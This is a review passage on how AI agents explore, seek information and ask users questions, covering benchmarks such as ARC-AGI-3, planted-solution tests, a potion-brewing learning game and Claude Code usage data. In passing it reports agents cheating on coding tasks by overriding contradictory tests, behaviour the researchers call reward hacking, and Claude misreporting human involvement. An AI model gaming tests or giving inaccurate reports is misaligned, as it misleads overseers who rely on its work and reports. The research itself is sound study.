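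Llama 3.1 70B processes its input through 80 successive layers. Pan and colleagues found the strongest signal for uncertainty in layer 2 and for empowerment in layer 72. The signal that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. They conclude that the model "thinks too fast", choosing before it has computed which elements are promising. When they switched off the empowerment signal, the model relied on empowerment even less, so the signal seems to affect behaviour.

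The evidence about timing is weaker. The model produces its answer only after the last layer, so information in layer 72 can still affect it. A signal in layer 1 that predicts the choice may reflect only which elements the model has used recently. Switching off the uncertainty signal made most of the model's answers invalid, which suggests that this part of the network does much more than track uncertainty. Pan and colleagues also examined only one model in this way, and it was not trained to reason at length.

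The success of o1 suggests that more time to think can help, whereas GPT-5-mini's results on JafariRaviz and colleagues' puzzles suggest that it may not. The results may differ because a player of Little Alchemy 2 can work out that a human is likely to be useful, and may even remember recipes that other players have published. An agent searching for the peak of a hidden curve has no such clues, so it has to decide to look elsewhere. The experiments in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also suggest that early commitment is not a fixed property of language models, since training can reduce it.

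### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test in which exploration is only part of the problem. The agent receives no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal, and reach it, over a series of levels. People can solve all of the games.

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions the agent needs as well as how far it gets. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that finishes a level by trying everything scores less than one that quickly works out the rules, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that an agent solved half the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that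 the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both models were tested with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.

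Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping the oldest part. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with this harness, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

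The harness also made a large difference for Sol. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building agents, claims that its own product had an even larger effect for Claude Opus 5. The model scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test, but the team reports a near-perfect score with its own harness in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

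These results agree with the findings of Krishnamurthy and colleagues with buttons and Park and colleagues on grids. An agent can explore well only if it can use what it has already learned, so a test of exploration is partly a test of the memory the harness provides. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model is unwilling or unable to explore.

Astra's scores are strong evidence that a current agent can explore unfamiliar places efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. The failures of GPT-4 and of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may therefore not apply to the newest models.

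The score doesn't measure exploration alone. ARC Prize designed the games to also test modeling the rules, choosing goals, and planning, and an agent can save actions by doing any of these better. ARC Prize observed that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually carry out the solution about as efficiently as people do. Most of the improvement since March could therefore have come from agents drawing better inferences from what they had seen, with little change in how they decided what to look at.

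The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The agent can learn what a button does from a single observation and never has to decide whether a good result was luck. Making that decision was the main difficulty in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandits and in Karim and Keon's laboratory, and Astra's score is little evidence of how it would handle that difficulty.

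According to OpenAI, the models don't know how ARC Prize will score them and can't see their score as they play. Astra used few actions without being told that actions were penalized. It may have assumed that they were, or it may have needed few because it understood the games quickly, so its score doesn't show whether it weighs the value of an action against the penalty for taking it.

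## Information that agents were not told to look for

In the exploration puzzles, the agent knew it was looking for something, but at work the most useful fact may be one that nobody has mentioned. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, and a file in the same folder explains that one branch writes dates with the day before the month. The agent may never list the folder's contents, so it doesn't find the file. It may see the file's name but not open it, so it doesn't use what it found. Or it may read the file and finish the job but ignore another file that would help only with next month's job, so it misses information that its current task doesn't reward it for learning.

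These failures have different remedies. A better search tool may help an agent that never finds the file, but it won't help an agent that has the file's name in its input and ignores it. Ignoring the file about next month's job is a mistake only if the agent can expect to do that job and to remember what it read.

### Solutions left in plain view

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents found information separately from whether they used it. For each task in three benchmarks, they placed a complete solution where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench, which has command-line jobs such as processing data, and SWE-Bench Verified, which has repairs to real software, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which has everyday errands in simulated apps for email, notes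 and payments, it was an extra command in the help text that lists the available apps, documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

The researchers wanted to measure what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They counted the solution as found if one of the agent's commands brought it into the input, and as used if any command referred to it, even just to read it. The agents made ten attempts at each task.

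| Benchmark and model | Found | Used | Success, no solution present | Success, solution present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 28.0% | 45.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
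| SWE-Bench Verified, Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | not reported | 42.2% |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| AppWorld, Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 34.7% | 34.5% |

(Command A is a model from the AI company Cohere, where most of the researchers work. They had trained this version further on command-line tasks.)

The gap was widest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, saw the documentation in 97.54% of attempts and called the command in 0.53%. Some agents in *AGENTABSTAIN* similarly continued after encountering a reason to stop in a tool's output.

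Reading a file takes one command. When Engländer and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to look for solution.sh and run it, its success rate on Terminal-Bench reached 81.7%, about 37 points higher than with no solution present. An agent that sees the file's name and doesn't look inside is under-exploring by the standard of net value, unless it has a reason to leave the file alone.

Even under the best settings, gpt-oss-120b ignored the solutions it found in most attempts. But on Terminal-Bench, the other two models used the solution in about 63% of the attempts in which they found it, so the paper's conclusion that agents ignore solutions in most attempts is too broad.

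To see how behaviour varies between attempts at the same task, they also calculated the chance that an agent uses the solution at least once in *k* attempts:

interaction@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts at the task, *c* is the number in which the agent used the solution, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For example, if an agent used the solution in two of ten attempts, the chance of it doing so at least once is 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of single attempts, but at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of the tasks. So on most tasks, the model opened the file in some attempts but not in others. On AppWorld, it used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 5.3% of the tasks.

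### Reasoning, tools and prompts

With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the solution much more often on two of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it used the solution in 11% of attempts at low reasoning effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. Part of this increase came from finding the solution more often, but use also rose from 18% to 46% among the attempts in which it found the solution. On SWE-Bench Verified, use rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, while on AppWorld it stayed close to zero at every level.

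By contrast, giving agents a dedicated file editor as well as a command line reduced their use of the solution in Engländer and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Verified. Use fell in all four combinations of model and harness, in one case from 21.5% to 19.0% and in another from 11.1% to 5.4%. Agents that used the solution did so at a similar point in the run with or without the editor, so the editor didn't merely delay them. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit instead of examining their surroundings.

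The editor also improved the agents' performance. In one harness, it raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on the original tasks from 5.8% to 50.8%. An agent that can do the repair itself gains less from a ready-made solution, so some of the drop in use may be reasonable. The result also fits poorly with the claim in the paper's abstract that the configurations with the most curiosity perform best on the unmodified benchmarks. This was true of the prompts, but the editor improved performance while reducing curiosity.

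With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench. Instructing it to explore before starting work raised this to 29.3%, and also instructing it to investigate every file it discovered raised it to 37.1%. Success on the original tasks also rose, from 40.0% to 44.5%, so opening files helped even when none contained the answer.

The main results for Terminal-Bench all come from this last prompt, so the figures of 37% to 50% describe agents that were told to open every file. The 23% figure is a better estimate of what gpt-oss-120b does when nobody directs it. Even with the instruction, gpt-oss-120b did not open the solution file in more than half of the attempts in which it saw the file.

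### Does using the solution look like cheating?

An agent may avoid a file labelled as the solution because running a ready-made answer looks like cheating on a test, a concern that most useful information doesn't raise. The prompts may have encouraged this avoidance by telling the agent to complete the task "all by yourself", although the rest of that sentence was about not asking the user for help. If agents avoided the solution because it looked like cheating, the low rates of use are weak evidence about whether they seek information.

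Engländer and colleagues tested the related idea that agents suspect a trap. For attempts in which the agent found the solution but never used it, they had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's reasoning over the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion. In most cases, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all, or mentioned it without any plan to look at it. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the share with no mention was 50% on Terminal-Bench, 78% on AppWorld and 97% on SWE-Bench Verified.

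The classification had no category for cheating. The closest category, an explicit preference for solving the task independently, accounted for at most 4.9% of cases for either model on any benchmark. It would probably have included agents that said using the solution was cheating, so agents rarely stated such objections.

It is harder to rule out that the agents held back because of scruples they did not state. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), some agents cheated on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. In 97% of the 467 episodes of cheating, the agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning. This suggests that agents aware of such an issue usually write about it, though the evidence comes from other models, and from agents that cheated instead of holding back.

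On the other hand, a model can leave out something it is able to report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave models written radiology cases that contained a lung nodule and a separate dangerous finding. GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but in nearly all cases when asked for all significant findings. Shin examined answers and not reasoning, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that a model may have registered something it doesn't mention.

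The agents' behaviour suggests that scruples did not keep many of them from using the solution, and it is better evidence than their silence. In one test on Terminal-Bench, the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, a name that programmers use for ordinary documentation. An agent can't tell from this name that the file contains the answer, and opening the file counts as using it. If scruples had kept many agents away from solution.sh, they should have opened README.md more often, but gpt-oss-120b used README.md in 37.5% of attempts and solution.sh in 37.1%. The variation between attempts is also evidence against scruples, because a settled objection to cheating should produce more consistent behaviour.

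Two other results are ambiguous. More reasoning led agents to use the solution more, which Engländer and colleagues argue is evidence that they were not deliberately avoiding it. But an agent that reasons for longer might also conclude that using the file is allowed. In another test, as soon as the agent first saw the file, it received a message asking it to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use rose from 37% to 53%. The message may have drawn the agent's attention to the file, or the agent may have taken it as permission to use the file.

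Reluctance to cheat therefore probably explains little of the failure on Terminal-Bench, but it can't be ruled out on AppWorld. Agents used the solution least often there, the documentation said that the command returned the solution, and the researchers did not try a neutral description. They could tell the explanations apart by telling some agents that they may use anything they find, or by replacing the solution with a useful fact that no examiner would object to.

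Newer models may also behave differently. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave a newer group of models hard coding tasks, and nearly all of them looked for an existing answer without being prompted. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and in 238 of them they reported the contradictory test to the user. With models like these, an experiment that leaves solutions where they can be found would measure whether the models are willing to use a solution as well as whether they notice it.

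### Training on one kind of task

Engländer and colleagues suspected that training on a narrow range of tasks makes agents less curious. They trained one version of Command A on a broad range of command-line tasks, one on AppWorld tasks, and one on software repairs. For each training task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and Command A learned from the shortest successful one.

The "used, if found" column in the table is the share of attempts in which the agent used the solution, divided by the share in which the agent found it.

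| Benchmark | Training tasks | Found | Used | Used, if found | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Command line | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% | 34.5% | 69.0% |
| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% | 44.2% | 66.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% | 45.1% | 83.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 65.2% | 40.8% | 63% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
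| Terminal-Bench | Software repairs | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% | 44.9% | 77.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command line | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% | 42.2% | 79.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% | 42.7% | 84.0% |

On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld used the solution less often than the version with broader training. It did better on a single attempt but slightly worse over ten, and the same happened on the original tasks. The researchers think narrow training makes an agent try a smaller range of approaches, so its extra attempts add less.

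On Terminal-Bench, the agents differed in how often they used the solution almost entirely because they differed in how often they found it. The version trained on AppWorld used it ten percentage points less often than the version trained on command-line tasks, but both used it 63% of the time once they had found it. The narrower AppWorld training seems to have made the agent look around less without making it more likely to ignore what it saw, a difference that a single curiosity score would not show.

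The experiment also doesn't show that fine-tuning removed curiosity the model had before. The researchers had no usable baseline, because a version trained only on general tool use solved just 5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and almost none of the AppWorld tasks. They can say only that agents used the solution less after training on some tasks than on others. Training on the shortest successful attempts may itself have discouraged the agents from looking around, since an attempt with a detour is less likely to be the shortest.

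Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of teaching agents to notice more, but none increased use of the solution. They selected training examples in which the agent began by investigating, they removed files partway through a run and later restored them, and they inserted disruptive turns from which the agent had to recover. They suspect that in normal training examples the output of each command fits the plan the agent is already following, so the agent learns to look for what it expects. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives this explanation some indirect support. As fine-tuning progressed, agents in many settings became more likely to persist with unsuitable actions after the researchers had replaced the task.

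### What agents know about a place they have worked in

An agent can also finish its work without learning much about its surroundings. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* with a method called Task2Quiz. The agent first carries out tasks in a text adventure game, such as fetching an object from another room. It then answers questions about where things are, which rooms connect and in what direction, which key fits which lock, and whether a particular box is locked.

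The full test has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The smallest worlds have three to five rooms, and the largest have 16 to 20 rooms and around 30 objects. A program chooses each set of tasks so that completing them all requires the agent to visit every reachable room and handle every reachable object. Other agent benchmarks would report only the success rate, which doesn't measure whether the agent remembers those rooms and objects.

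| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz, all questions | Quiz, locations | Quiz, hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 43.7% |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but had the lowest quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed the fewest and had the highest. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest worlds and far fewer in the largest, but its quiz score changed little. Liu and colleagues conclude that success at tasks is a poor guide to what an agent understands about its environment.

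Qwen3-32B may not have known the most, because an agent that fails its tasks early may face an easier quiz. If an agent never had a chance to observe a fact, the correct response is that the question can't be answered. For example, an agent has to try to open a box to find out that it is locked. An agent that fails early may see little of the world, and the right response to many of its questions will then be that it doesn't know.

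This rule also weakens the researchers' main explanation, that agents did badly on hidden properties because they lacked the incentive to explore. An agent that never touched the box loses the point only if it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A low score on hidden properties could therefore mean that the agent tried the box and forgot the result, or that it never tried the box and claimed to know. The researchers describe the quiz as measuring memory and reasoning when the agent has had enough exposure. To measure exploration, they would need to report how many facts each agent uncovered.

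The results for memory are easier to interpret. For the three open models, the researchers replaced the full record of the run with software that stores and retrieves notes. The models completed fewer tasks in every combination of model and software. Quiz scores mostly fell too, although one system, A-MEM, raised them slightly for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B. Performance probably fell because summaries discard details that seemed unimportant at the time, such as which door was on the east side.

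### Learning what no task rewards

Unlike Task2Quiz, where the researchers choose the tasks, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose what to work on. The agent plays a potion-brewing game that 175 people had played in an earlier study. Each of the six potions has a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. In each round, the player picks a potion and its ingredients, then finds out whether the recipe was right.

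After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, the player has 144 rounds of free choice. The player then takes an unannounced test that requires making every potion four times. The test also includes two new potions whose recipes the player could work out from the others.

The test is needed to tell learning from repetition. In the rounds of free choice, a player who discovers one recipe and brews it for the rest of the game succeeds nearly every time, while a player who moves on to the other potions looks worse, because each new recipe takes several attempts. On the test, someone who knows only one of the six recipes should score about 17%, apart from lucky guesses, while someone who has learned them all can score 100%.

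Agents had enough time to learn every recipe. In the researchers' example, four potions have 12 possible recipes each and two have 24, so trying every possibility would take at most 96 rounds.

| Player | Success in free choice | Success in test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
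| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

(These are averages over 50 games for each model. Centaur is a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.)

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B usually found an easy recipe and kept using it. In its median game, GPT-5 had a perfect record during free choice but scored 17% in the test, exactly the score expected from knowing one recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, most often the first on the list, but rarely found the recipe. Centaur changed potions more often than people did but still learned little. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned almost everything, so not all language models share the narrow focus of GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B.

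GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these games. When Molinaro and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, its success during free choice rose to 99%, but its test score rose only to 32%, and it repeated its previous choice 98% of the time. Qwen3 32B's test score doubled to 38%. Telling the models to act like university students in a psychology study changed little, as did replacing the potions with invented words.

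It isn't clear that GPT-5 made a mistake. The prompt described the rules but didn't state an aim or hint that other recipes would matter later. If the aim is to fill the flask, repeating a known recipe is ideal, and by Good's theorem the other five recipes have no value to an agent that will never need them. Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour as a form of reward hacking, but that term usually means earning a reward without doing the intended task, and the prompt didn't specify the intended task.

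People also had no warning of the test and earned nothing extra for learning recipes, yet many learned several. The researchers attribute this largely to intrinsic motivation, but people may get bored with a single potion, and students in a psychology experiment may guess that a test is coming.

Results from a different game suggest that the models don't repeat choices only out of reasonable indifference. The player fills nets with one kind of seafood at a time, and loses the contents of the current net by switching to another kind. This time, the prompt included an instruction to score as many points as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 games, once in each. GPT-5 also held on to its choices for longer than people did, and filled an average of 36.7 nets, compared with 38.6 for people. The results indicate that these two models tend to stick with a choice even when doing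 so loses points, but the game doesn't test information-seeking because all the offers are in view.

The researchers also checked whether the text version of the potion game had caused the differences. People had played as apprentices on a website with pictures, while the models read a written description. GPT-5.4, which can operate a web browser, therefore played on a copy of the original website with the original instructions. It chose the same potion again 84% of the time and scored 18% in the test, so neither the text format nor the missing instructions can fully explain the narrow focus.

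However, GPT-5.4 often repeated the same wrong ingredients, whereas GPT-5 had repeated a recipe that worked. GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 27% of the free rounds on average, and in its median game it never succeeded. The check is therefore weak evidence that newer models settle for a known success. Difficulty reading or operating the website may also have contributed to its failures, which the researchers acknowledge could happen in such a test.

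In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026), two small Qwen models got better at operating graphical interfaces during a training phase without rewards, though the larger model ended up worse on some tests. The researchers compare this improvement with that of the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats, which learned their way around a maze before there was any food in it. The experiment shows that unrewarded experience can change a model during training, but unlike the potion game, it doesn't test whether an agent chooses to gather knowledge.

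*Look Before You Leap* counted how many key objects, places and states agents discovered when they explored without a task. When the exploration was shallow or repetitive, giving its results to another agent could make that agent worse at later tasks.

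## What agents do in real use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks, and if there was a user, a program usually simulated them. Records of ordinary use come from people who want the work done, phrase requests in their own way, and lose time or money when an agent guesses wrong. These records also cover a much wider range of tasks than any benchmark.

However, these records don't show when the agent should have asked. Suppose an agent moving customer records assumes that dates put the day before the month, and the user accepts the result. The agent may have guessed correctly, or the user may not have noticed the mistake yet. Even if the user complains, the record doesn't show how they would have answered a question, or how much they would have minded being asked. *LHAW* could compare the same task with and without an ask tool, but a real session happens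 only once. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, which may partly solve this problem. Researchers could rerun a session with a question added, although the simulated user would know only what the real one had revealed.

Outside researchers also have limited access to data on real use, most of which is held by a handful of AI companies, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research*. They can use the analyses these companies publish, which often address the companies' own questions, or public datasets, which lean towards casual use. Public datasets may also lack the data needed to study agents' questions. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), one earlier dataset has the code changes that agents proposed but not the logs of how they made them, and another has logs without the prompts or the agents' output. AgentLogs includes all of these, but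 nearly all of its sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

### When Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude itself assigned the labels, including how complex each task was. The researchers checked these labels against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from reading users' sessions.

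Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. An agent following the net-value rule would probably show the same pattern, because complex tasks usually leave more for the user to decide.

But a complex task also gives the agent more occasions to ask. If a simple task involves two choices and a complex one ten, an agent that asks twice as often on the complex task is asking about a smaller share of its choices. The labels could also exaggerate the pattern, because the model that rates complexity may rate a session as more complex when it contains many questions. Pu and colleagues measured how serious each gap was, so their finding that Sonnet 4.5 asked more about serious gaps is stronger evidence of good judgement than this result.

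Anthropic also reports that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that the difference grew with task complexity. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as people interrupted. This ratio is separate from the one between complex and simple tasks, which is also "more than twice". It is weaker evidence about information-seeking, because it would fall if users watched more closely and interrupted more, even if Claude asked just as many questions. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts.)

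How much a question from the agent delays the work probably varies a lot between sessions. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the keyboard when it ended. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. The user may have left during a turn that long, and a question could then hold up the work until they return.

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on Claude. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Some agents may have had nobody to ask even on highly complex tasks, where they had the most reason to ask.

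Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Average rates of asking therefore reveal little about whether agents take more care before steps they can't undo. Ji et al. and *AGENTABSTAIN* both found that agents were no more cautious than usual before such steps.

### Why Claude stops

Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists only the most common reasons, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

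| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
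| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to fill the kind of gap that experimenters create by deleting part of an instruction. Benchmarks of underspecified tasks may therefore leave out most of the reasons that agents turn to their users. When Claude offered a choice of approaches, it may have had all the facts about the code and needed only to know which result the user preferred. When an agent asks for credentials, it may know exactly what to do but lack the access to do it.

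In 32% of the interruptions, the user supplied missing context or a correction, some of which Claude might have obtained earlier by asking. But this category includes both facts that only the user knew and mistakes that Claude could have found by itself, so we can't tell from it how often Claude should have asked.

Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features might also affect the results, such as Plan Mode, in which Claude prepares a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything. A user who turns this on has asked for a pause, so some of the stops to offer a choice may reflect the feature more than Claude's judgement. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. This training is meant to produce the pattern seen in the sessions, whether Claude estimates the value of each answer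 or has learned that certain kinds of task call for a question.

### Sessions from outside the company

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. They found that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". This can be true alongside Anthropic's main finding about questions, which is a ratio. A rate that doubles from 1% to 2%, for example, is still low.

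Users interrupted the agents in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. Asking a question first could have prevented some of the corrections, but a user who reports a crash may have had nothing to tell the agent beforehand.

A draft can also take the place of a question. The most common type of user in Baumann and colleagues' data was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but corrects the agent's work in detail. With such a user, the agent can guess, show the result and wait for corrections. This may be quicker than asking a list of questions, especially if the user finds it easier to criticise a draft than to describe what they want. But the user has to read the draft, and the agent may have to redo it. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' saved work, and users deleted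 most of the rest. The sessions don't show how much of this waste a question would have avoided.

The developers in this dataset chose to publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters who may not represent other users. Some of the public datasets also overlap, so they don't provide independent evidence. For example, 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) come from SWE-chat.

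### How agents search in practice

Records of searches show how agents search but, like records of questions, they don't show whether the agent would have been right without the information. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the median number of searches per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, and some prompts led to well over ten. Claude sent one query at a time, whereas ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several at once.

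The difference matters for the net-value rule. In Weitzman's problem, Pandora opens one box at a time, so she can stop as soon as she finds something good enough. An agent that sends four queries together gets its results sooner, but it runs all four even if the first would have been enough. Claude's lower count could partly reflect this. However, the harness typically specifies how freely an agent can combine queries, so the companies' instructions may explain the difference in counts better than the models themselves do.

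*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service. The requests formed 3.97 million sessions, or about 3.6 requests per session. When an agent changed its query, an average of 54% of the new terms had appeared in results it had already retrieved. This suggests that agents use what they find to decide what to search for next. But queries and pages about the same subject tend to share vocabulary, so some of the overlap would occur even if agents ignored the results.

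### Questions meant to make the user think

Most of the questions discussed so far would help the agent do its job. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined questions that might instead lead the user to explore a subject further. They used three public collections of real chatbot conversations and a fourth, OASST1, in which people wrote the assistant's replies.

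In this study, a question counts as curiosity-oriented if it invites the user to look for explanations, evidence, alternatives or other points of view. "What assumptions are you making?" is an example. Questions such as "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?" don't count. GPT-5-mini classified the questions, and human annotators agreed with 92% of its judgements about whether a question was curiosity-oriented.

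| Collection | Questions to the user | Curiosity-oriented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| OASST1 (human-written) | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |

These shares are higher than the 17% to 28% in Borah and colleagues' summary. The lower range is close to what we get if we also count text that only looked like a question to the user, such as quiz items and lines of dialogue in stories. Curiosity-oriented questions made up 54% of GPT-4's questions and 20% of Llama-2-7b-chat's, so the researchers' description of them as rare doesn't fit every model. However, the two models had different users and topics, and both are several generations old. The figures are shares of questions, so they don't show how often a model asks one.

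Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" only for observable behaviour and make no claim about a model's inner states, so a high share would not be evidence that a model wants to know things. Their categories also differ from the ones that matter for agents. They classify a request for a fact that the model needs to finish the job as non-curiosity, although it is the clearest case of instrumental information-seeking. They count asking users about their assumptions as curiosity even if the answer is of no use to the model.

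### Do these questions make users more curious?

To find out how users responded, Borah and colleagues paired each curiosity-oriented question with another kind of question from the same model family and on the same broad topic, matching them on features such as the length of the user's previous message. In the three collections of real chats, the share of users who expressed curiosity in their next message was 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points higher after a curiosity-oriented question. In OASST1, the difference was only 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

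The researchers say that these are associations, not causal effects, because nobody assigned the questions at random. Models tend to ask curiosity-oriented questions when the user is already exploring a subject. In WildChat, for example, 69.5% of the questions that followed a message about an argument or reasoning were curiosity-oriented. A user who writes such a message may well continue to express curiosity whatever the model asks.

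Matching didn't remove this problem. Across the four collections, users who received curiosity-oriented questions had already written messages that were about a third of a standard deviation longer and had about a quarter of a standard deviation more signs of reasoning. The association between these questions and signs of reasoning in the next message was also strongest among users who had shown the most signs beforehand. We would expect this if interested users prompt these questions, though the questions may also encourage people who are already interested.

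A separate analysis followed conversations for five more user messages. After curiosity-oriented questions, users expressed slightly less curiosity in the first three messages, about the same in the fourth, and 1.4 points more in the fifth. Borah and colleagues suggest that curiosity may emerge gradually, but every difference was small enough to be due to chance.

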